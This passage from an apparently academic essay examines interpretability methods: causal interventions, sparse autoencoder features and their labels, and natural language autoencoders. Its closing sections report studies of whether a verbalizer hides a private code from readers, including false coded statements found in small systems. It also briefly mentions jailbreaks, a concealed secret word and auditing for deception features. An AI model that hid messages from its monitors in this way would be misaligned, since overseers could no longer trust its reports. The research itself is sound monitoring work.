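One of their examples, which resembles the Dallas case, uses a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen. When each layer had a separate transcoder, the graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a single early step. If the original model builds up its answer gradually, the simpler graph misrepresents how it gets from city to country. The "Texas" step could likewise be simpler in the graph than it is in Claude.

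The method also guarantees some agreement, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas case shows only what can happen inside a model.

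### Matching any network to any algorithm

Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Testing for causal abstraction requires choosing a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If that map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions that start from real inputs.

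The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer each possible output can be produced by some activation. A complicated enough map can then run the algorithm itself. It recovers the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and selects an activation that makes the network produce that output. The theorem also requires that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm.

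Sutter and colleagues tested small Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not solve the task.

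If causal role fixes content and a random network can have any causal role, the view allows far too many representations. The obvious remedy is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, a linear map came close to a perfect match only when the largest model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. A linear pattern is also easy for later layers to read. But Sutter and colleagues can't find a principled reason to rule out non-linear maps, and small recurrent networks do sometimes store sequences in a non-linear form. This leaves them with a dilemma, because a linear map may miss real structure and a more flexible map may find structure that isn't there.

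Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanation trivial. In their view, a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the algorithm doesn't explain well what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child really compares two relations, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. The flexible maps do poorly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy fell sharply.

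Geiger and colleagues add that the maps are strikingly hard to learn, but the flexible map had trouble matching only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the same-or-different task. The test on new inputs is a more convincing reply, though it makes claims about content depend on how widely researchers have tested the match.

This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment. Its features are directions, and the researchers trained the transcoder to imitate Claude's layers, not to make the swap succeed. They also took the "California" features from a separate prompt instead of searching for a pattern that would produce "Sacramento". They still had some freedom in choosing the strength and layer of the swap.

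### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can be misleading. In late 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which intervening on a direction can change the output as predicted, but do so by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but raising it would make the model reply in French. Copying either entry alone from a French run to an English run has no effect on the reply, because the first is never used and the second is the same in both runs.

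Now suppose a researcher copies the value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the French activation to the English one. That value is about 0.71 for French and 0 for English, so the English activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). Because the second entry has risen, the model replies in French. The diagonal direction combines the first entry, which correlates with French but is ignored by the model, with the second, which can switch the reply to French but which the model never normally uses. The researcher could therefore mistake it for the direction that represents French.

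Makelov and colleagues proposed separating the part of a direction that can affect later layers from the part that can't. In the toy case, the part that can is the second entry, and copying it alone changes nothing, which exposes the illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in January 2024 that this test also rejects reasonable explanations, because networks often spread a variable over several components, some of which may have no effect on their own. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

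Both sides made a valid point. A distributed variable can be real even if one part of it is inactive. But a successful swap doesn't prove that the model normally computes its answer that way, so researchers also need to check whether the pathway is active without an intervention.

### Components that compensate for a loss

Removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They found attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that copied the correct name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had previously done little took over much of the copying. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar self-repair in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even though training had never involved switching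 components off at random.

If removing a component leaves the answer unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the component has no role. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that mechanisms working in parallel may matter even if none of them is strictly necessary. Researchers can measure the effect immediately after the intervention, before later components can compensate, or they can replace information instead of removing it. A backup might make up for a missing "Texas" signal, but it is less likely to counteract a clear "California" signal.

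Self-repair also makes it harder to match a model to an algorithm. An algorithm with one variable for the correct name may predict the result of every interchange intervention but wrongly predict that removing the main heads will make the model fail. To match both results, the algorithm needs a backup variable that matters only when the main one is missing.

### Stating what an intervention estimates

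All these disputes are partly about how much a researcher can claim from an intervention. Joshi and colleagues propose stating every interpretability claim in the language of causal inference. They say researchers should specify the estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the class of interventions the claim covers, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence).

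Their refusal example covers interventions as well as probes. If changing an activation makes a model refuse more requests, the researcher can say that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A claim that the change would have made the model refuse one particular request needs evidence about that request.

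Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of an experiment with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, two explanations of a feature can remain equivalent until somebody tries an intervention for which they predict different results.

For the Dallas experiment, the estimand could be the change in the probability of "Sacramento" on that prompt. The interventions would be swaps of the "Texas" and "California" clusters at stated layers and strengths. The equivalence class would include a cluster that represents Texas and one that is only a cue for naming a capital. Asking the model for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas could distinguish the two. The swap should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles if the cluster represents Texas, but leave it at Houston if the cluster is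 only a cue for naming a capital.

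## The view that feature labels are researchers' descriptions, not contents found in the model

The function-based and causal-role views disagree about where a feature's content comes from, but both assume that it has content that a label can describe correctly or incorrectly. Some philosophers reject this assumption and treat labels such as "Texas" and "French text" as descriptions that researchers write for their own purposes.

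This view has two versions, and a person can accept either without the other. In Frances Egan's pragmatic version, attributions of content are never part of a scientific explanation, only a way of presenting it. In Jumbly Grindrod's holist version, language models do capture meaning, but that meaning lies in relations of similarity among many items, so no single feature carries a piece of it.

### Content as a gloss

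In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan argues that the internal states scientists describe are real (realism about vehicles), but that what a state represents depends partly on what the scientists want to explain (pragmatism about content). Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* adds that a state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. She doesn't treat content as a fiction, and Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents her position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

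Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument in order to oppose it. Egan divides a theory of the brain into the "theory proper" and a "gloss". The theory proper covers the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and the things in the world with which its states reliably correlate. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. Content would belong in the theory proper only if scientists used it to tell states apart and a natural relation, rather than convenience, determined what it was. Egan thinks neither is true, so she places content in the gloss. For example, activity in one region of the brain correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. Scientists write "face" because their readers want to know about face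 recognition.

Feature labels fit this account well. A researcher can list the weights of the French direction, the passages that score high on it, and the changes in output when someone raises or lowers it. The label "French text" summarises that list without adding a prediction. The feature's occasional activity on Catalan is then no longer a puzzle, because the choice of label depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who filters documents by language has reason to write "French or Catalan", while someone who studies how the model chooses the language of its reply may prefer "French". On this account, no fact beyond those purposes makes one label right. A drawback is that whether the feature misrepresented the Catalan passage also depends on the label, although a researcher can still say that the model failed at a task.

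### A reply from the study of face recognition

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions and argues that content meets them in at least one case, a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. They used the landmarks to derive 25 numbers for a face's shape, each combining features such as hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 numbers described its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. They then showed the monkeys artificial faces with random values for all 50 numbers and recorded how individual cells fired.

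Each cell multiplies the 50 numbers by its own 50 weights and adds the results, as a researcher does to score an activation along a direction. Most cells in one region of the brain give weight to shape, while most in another give weight to appearance.

Chang and Tsao distinguish the two kinds of cell by whether they respond to shape or to appearance. Heemskerk argues that this is a difference in content, because neither function nor location can distinguish them. Both kinds share the same function, and each region contains some cells of the other kind. One could object that cells with different weights have different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which make sense only as a record of how a cell responds to something outside the brain.

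Egan also requires that a change in content would change the system. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat like a mannequin's but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to carry information about the sounds. The monkeys would either stop recognising faces or recognise them by a different method, and either outcome would change the system.

Heemskerk finds the natural relation in the limits on what the brain can take in and read out. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal respond to any higher rate as if it were 50. A researcher with a recording could tell the two colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference is not part of what the neuron represents.

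This is a good argument against the claim that mathematics alone tells states apart, but a weaker one for content. Egan already counts reliable correlations as part of the theory proper, so she could say that the explanation needs only a cell's correlation with shape and the ability of later areas to read it. Heemskerk answers that content is narrower than correlation, since faces also correlate with hands, and hands explain nothing about face recognition. The remaining disagreement may be mostly about whether a correlation that the brain can read should be called "content". Heemskerk concedes that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could read from the cells, and that the brain's own ability to read them needs more testing.

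Other critics focus on how Egan separates vehicles and computations from content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that content belongs in the theory proper because it helps scientists identify the vehicles. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that if content helped to define a computation, the computation would also be partly a gloss, which Egan cannot accept.

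These objections also apply to language models. The units of a sparse autoencoder all compute the same kind of function, and researchers tell them apart by what they respond to, as Deng and colleagues did with their French units. But Heemskerk's defence would protect few existing labels, because it covers only terms that researchers have defined precisely enough to vary in an experiment. By that standard, even Chang and Tsao's cells don't represent faces, because the study gives "shape" a technical definition but never defines "face". "French text" is also an everyday term, and a labelling model usually writes such a label without any evidence of what later layers can read. Until researchers supply both the definition and the evidence, the label is a gloss by Heemskerk's test as well as Egan's.

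### Meaning as a matter of neighbours

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks what picture of word meaning language models embody, without claiming that it is correct for human language. A model represents words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The dimensions have no readable meaning of their own. Researchers treat two spaces as capturing a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Grindrod takes this to be a form of holism, the thesis that a word has its meaning because of its relations to many other words.

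A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding features together. This seems to support the view that the activation for "king" is a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and that the word gets its meaning from these parts rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features could be parts of an activation without being parts of a meaning. Suppose every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Many of the strips will be identical, and the same strip can help to rebuild many different words, but no strip is part of any word's meaning.

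Whether features are parts of meanings therefore depends on what they respond to, so Grindrod looks at actual labels. One example is the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes growing grim about the mouth. In a single-layer model, only four features contribute noticeably to the word's activation. Their labels describe "grow" and "grown", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "I", and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature reaches 45 per cent of its maximum, and the other three reach between 8 and 15 per cent. One feature supplies almost the whole meaning of the word, while the others add grammar and context. Grindrod deliberately chose an example that favours the rival picture, since most words activate more features, including some that are hard to interpret as part of the meaning.

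Grindrod also randomly sampled 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their labels refer to salt, roofing materials, air-conditioning systems, sports injuries, a keyword in computer code, and pilots' credentials. It's hard to see these as the basic ingredients of other words' meanings.

Grindrod attributes this specificity partly to researchers choosing the number of features before they train an autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues used 4,096 features in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million a year later. When an autoencoder has more features than the vocabulary has words, training does not push it to find what is fundamental.

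The reward for using few features at a time has a similar effect. A small autoencoder might learn *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the six combinations, such as *blue square*, and use only one. If an autoencoder has a feature for the name Lily, its feature for women's names may come to cover only the others. Researchers have tried to correct this with Matryoshka autoencoders, which train some groups of features to be more general than others. In Grindrod's sample, the most general group included a feature for forms of the verb "to be", but also one for error handling in a particular kind of code compilation.

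Grindrod concludes that features are not more basic than words, but are further items in the same network of similarities. This requires the features to be countable, although the space is continuous and has another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing, and that we should not expect, for example, a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

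The argument is effective against the claim that features are parts of word meanings, but that claim is narrow. The French direction could represent the language of a passage without being part of the meaning of any word in it. The evidence is also limited to a few dozen labels, most of them automatic, and Grindrod notes that the automatic label for one of the four "growing" features seems partly inaccurate. Holism doesn't make labels false, and Grindrod accepts that many features are meaningful. But under holism, the label "French text" can't capture a feature's meaning on its own, because that meaning also depends on how close the feature lies to the features for Catalan, Spanish or France.

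### The case that features are really there

The opposite extreme is the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of features that each have one direction and one meaning people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Some researchers hoped to use such a catalogue for safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites the hope of using one to confirm that a model will never lie.

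There is good support for the weaker claim that feature labels are more than convenient summaries of passages. Autoencoders are trained without labels, yet many of their features respond to things that people recognise. Features can also change what a model does. When Templeton and colleagues strongly activated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude talked about nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. This effect would be surprising if "Golden Gate Bridge" merely summarised some passages. Grindrod agrees that successful steering suggests that features have a causal role, though steering often requires strong activation, which can reduce a model's output to nonsense.

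Egan could accept all of this, because a feature's effects belong to the theory proper. As with other interventions, success doesn't show that the model computes with the concept, since the direction may work by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Steering results also don't show that autoencoder features are the right units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of how well researchers can make a Llama model reply in a chosen language. Directions computed directly from differences between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. The same calculation with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

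A further difficulty for the strong hypothesis is that, as Daniel Dennett argued, a system can act on knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. A chess program may choose a move because of a long search through continuations, without any internal state that represents the reason. If language models have knowledge of this kind, even a perfect catalogue of features would leave it out.

### Whether there is one right set of features

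If a model had a single correct list of features, different autoencoders should find roughly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so its list was incomplete. Leask then trained one autoencoder on another's features and found that many features of larger autoencoders split into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the larger list was not made of basic units. Grindrod hesitates to rely on this result because it concerns so few autoencoders.

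Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed, training two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other run. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

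Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 per cent. Some unshared features had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The nearest available counterpart in the other run concerned characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders give a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

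Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8 per cent.

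Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly offset how rarely the unstable ones were active. Labels for unstable features mostly described surface patterns such as fragments of words. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic labels could still score well. Stability therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned.

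Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were not just noise, since in each run they lay mostly within a similar region of the activation space. Different features can describe a similar region, just as two people can describe positions on the same flat surface using different axes. One might measure distances north and east, and the other distances along two diagonals.

The researchers tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective size of around 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so agreement on it is weak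 evidence about any particular concept.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that feature stability depends heavily on the sparsity setting used in training. They trained three autoencoders on Pythia 70M at each of three levels of sparsity. With 64 features active at once, 64 per cent were stable across all three runs, compared with 56 per cent with 128 active and 3 per cent with 256. Many features at the 256 setting were never active, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

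They also checked whether matched features were the same feature or nearby directions in a shared region. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. So at the two lower settings, many individual features recur, and the stable part of a dictionary is more than a shared subspace. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result, where the shared-region explanation applied to features that don't recur. In both studies every run used the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find. Lim and colleagues add that features active on the same tokens may still have different causal roles.

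Joshi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this instability, which is that many sparse decompositions can fit the same activations about equally well. One solution may have separate units for speech and music while another blends them, and we can't tell from a good fit which is right without further assumptions about the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for explanations that stay the same at a higher level even when individual features change.

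This is strong evidence against a single complete catalogue of features, but much weaker evidence against representational content itself. A country can be divided into counties or into river basins, and both divisions are real. Similarly, a feature that appears in only one run out of nine may still respond to Supreme Court citations exactly as its label describes, though its absence from the other runs casts doubt on whether the model itself uses that direction as a unit.

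### What a label can still warrant

If Egan is right, the label "this feature represents French text" can't transfer in the sense a realist wants, because there is no content in the model for it to describe correctly. The label can still transfer on an instrumental reading, as shorthand for the predictions that the feature will activate strongly on new French passages and that raising it will perhaps produce more French in the output. On this reading, the label is good if those predictions hold. "Tax law" would still be a bad label for the same feature, because the predictions it implies would fail.

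On Grindrod's view, a label alone would leave out much of what gives a feature its meaning. Researchers could extend this view by reporting a feature's neighbours along with its label and checking whether a matching feature in another autoencoder has similar neighbours. A claim like "closer to Catalan than to Chinese" might then hold in both autoencoders even where the label "French text" was too simple.

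Many practical uses of labels need only the instrumental reading. Researchers can use labels to search for features worth testing, sort text, find suspicious training examples or choose a feature for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of what it does inside the model is wrong. They describe a system that removes language-related features from representations of text so that a search can match documents across languages. The search works equally well whether or not the model itself represents languages.

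These uses still need evidence from new data. Joshi and colleagues warn that classifiers built on autoencoder features can fail when the inputs change.

Feature dictionaries are least reliable for uses that depend on a complete list of features. An auditor who finds no feature labelled "deception" can't conclude that the model has no such representation, because another training run of the dictionary might have produced one. Even when a dictionary contains the right feature, its inactivity on an input doesn't show that the information is absent, because a more specific feature may be active instead.

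## The view that a text carries an activation's content if the activation can be rebuilt from it

Egan and Grindrod both doubt that a short label could state what a single feature represents. The reconstruction view avoids the question because it concerns a text about the whole activation, and doesn't require dividing the activation into features or saying what any part of it is for. On this view, if a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must have carried what was in the activation.

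The plainest statements of this view accompany the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate, so its researchers judge an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. According to the model card for a released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, an NLA lets people read out what an activation "means" and measure how much of it the description captured. The technical paper is more cautious. It mainly claims that training for reconstruction also happens to produce informative texts, which experiments can test.

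### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study, called the target. One of them, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the target. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally starts by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a fixed factor, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

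The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through in the main experiments. Its input is the verbalizer's text inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map, plus a constant, then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor receives neither the original activation nor the passage the target model was processing, so its only information about a particular activation comes from the text.

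### The loss and the reconstruction score

Write h for the original activation, z for the text and AR(z) for the reconstruction. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average covers many activations and the different texts that the verbalizer might write about each. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore write the reward as −2(1 − cos). The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for one that points the opposite way.

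Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6) for a French passage and (0.8, −0.6) for an English one. Their average is (0.8, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 0.36 from it. The verbalizer writes "French text" for the first and "English text" for the second, and the reconstructor turns these into (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.32² = 0.128 in both cases, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.128/0.36, or about 0.64.

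The FVE doesn't depend on what the words mean. It would still be 0.64 if the verbalizer wrote "tax law" for the French passage and "poetry" for the English one, provided the reconstructor had learned to turn those phrases into the same two vectors.

FVE weights each property by how much it changes the activation, so an FVE of 0.64 doesn't mean that the text mentions 64 per cent of the properties the activation represents. If the user's nationality accounted for 1 per cent of the variance, the verbalizer could leave it out of every text and the FVE would fall by only about 0.01.

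### Training the pair

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if they started with plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore began with supervised training on summaries. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

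The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no more summaries. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several candidate texts about each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each text. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like those that gave better reconstructions than the other candidates for the same activation. The same step also updates the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on those texts.

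A penalty limits how far the verbalizer can drift from the style it learned from the summaries. Apart from a rescaling of the reward, the verbalizer is trying to maximise

E[−‖h − AR(z)‖²] − β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities for the next token have moved from those it had after the supervised stage. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01 in their own NLAs for Qwen3-8B. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the penalty discourages descriptions that the reconstructor could exploit but a person couldn't understand.

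The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Why the texts are about the activation at all

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the objective doesn't require a text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, makes the same point in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* and adds that the texts often had the right topic but didn't look like good descriptions of what the model was thinking.

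Training could have gone wrong in two ways. The verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code, or the verbalizer could have copied out the passage, from which the reconstructor could easily recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the supervised start with preventing a private code. They argue that language models already have some ability to describe their own activations, and that the summaries give the verbalizer a coherent style to build on. In some early runs without this stage, the texts turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. Copying is limited because the texts are under 500 tokens and many of the passages are longer, though the verbalizer does sometimes quote whole sentences. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce a private code, but they haven't seen this happen.

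Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the summaries matter by changing them. For one Qwen2.5-7B NLA, they ended every summary with the remark that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the remark, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, presumably because repeating the same words after every activation doesn't help to tell activations apart. For another NLA, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. Its FVE was 0.33 at the start of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary NLA, but by the end the gap had narrowed to 0.68 compared with 0.70. Over 99 per cent of its claims about the passages were still implausible, compared with about 92 per cent for the ordinary NLA.

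These results support the explanation that the supervised start matters, but they fit poorly with the reconstruction view. Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for rebuilding the activation but hardly corrected false text. The ordinary NLA's claims were more plausible mostly because of Claude's summaries, and the two NLAs' final scores were nearly the same. Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the gap might differ at a larger scale. They also found that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, which may have given the reconstructor most of what it needed.

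### Whether a better score brings more information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore argue for the method empirically. They tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks with known answers. In one task, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one. A grader then has to tell from the explanations which it is. Scores on all five tasks improved as the FVE rose.

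Some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent, so nearly all of its success came from the initial supervised training. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also note that a language model with access to the original passage would probably do well on every task. The tests can therefore compare stages of training, but they can't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the passage would miss. The FVE also doesn't reliably rank NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tasks.

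Bazzani and Mossing found that, within a single training run, reconstruction can improve without the text becoming more informative. They followed 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the verbalizers got worse at identifying when a piece of prose was written and at naming a plausible technique behind Qwen's answer to a maths problem. Scores stayed flat on two other tests, including one about the age of a blog's author. For most of the run, the verbalizers kept getting better at recovering a secret word that a model had learned to conceal.

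Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the text may lose useful information when other information helps the reconstructor more. Alternatively, the scores could be flat because the activations contain little information about an author's age. Either way, a rising FVE is evidence that the texts contain more of the information that accounts for variation in the activations, which need not include what a researcher wants to know.

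Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compare NLA explanations with the sparse autoencoder features active on the same activations. They report strong agreement, though they found it hard to measure because the explanations make more specific claims than the features' labels. This agreement is only partly independent support, because a language model usually writes the labels after reading passages, and the verbalizer starts from summaries of passages. The two could therefore agree about a text's topic without either being right about what the model being studied does with the text.

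Blasi Núñez and colleagues found more direct evidence that the texts follow the activation. They used the released NLAs for four open models and combined activations by arithmetic, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give something close to "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the expected fourth word appeared in 80 to 87 per cent of the verbalizers' texts, and the subtracted word almost never did. In analogies where the activation for the third word ("woman") had never led to the expected word on its own, that word still appeared in 77 to 82 per cent of texts. No passage had produced these combined vectors, so guessing at a source passage can't explain the verbalizers' success. The result covers single words and simple relations, and it weakened at later tokens in the three smaller models.

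### Tests for hidden codes

If the verbalizer hid a code in its word choice or the order of its points, rewriting the text should destroy the code and lower the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but both changes delete information, so we would expect a loss with or without a code.

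Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, having predicted that it would reveal a private dialect. Another model rewrote explanations from 60 conversations without changing their meaning. Denamganaï measured how far this moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The typical rewrite moved it by only 2.1 per cent, so the prediction failed. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2 per cent, which suggests that any special convention lies more in word order than in vocabulary. About one rewrite in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance, and Denamganaï found no way to identify these rewrites by reading them. The rewriting model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some habits with the verbalizer.

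These tests can find a code that depends on phrasing, but they would probably miss one that depends on subject matter. If the verbalizer in the numerical example used "tax law" as a code for French passages, the reconstructor might still rebuild the French activation after the text was paraphrased as "legislation on taxes" or translated.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial systems. The passages came from templates with slots, so Dingeto knew what each activation could contain. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer produced false statements that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a slot that the target model hadn't yet processed, so the words couldn't have described anything in the activation.

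Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor. The share of statements in the coded slots that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True statements remained as useful as before, which they should not have done if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

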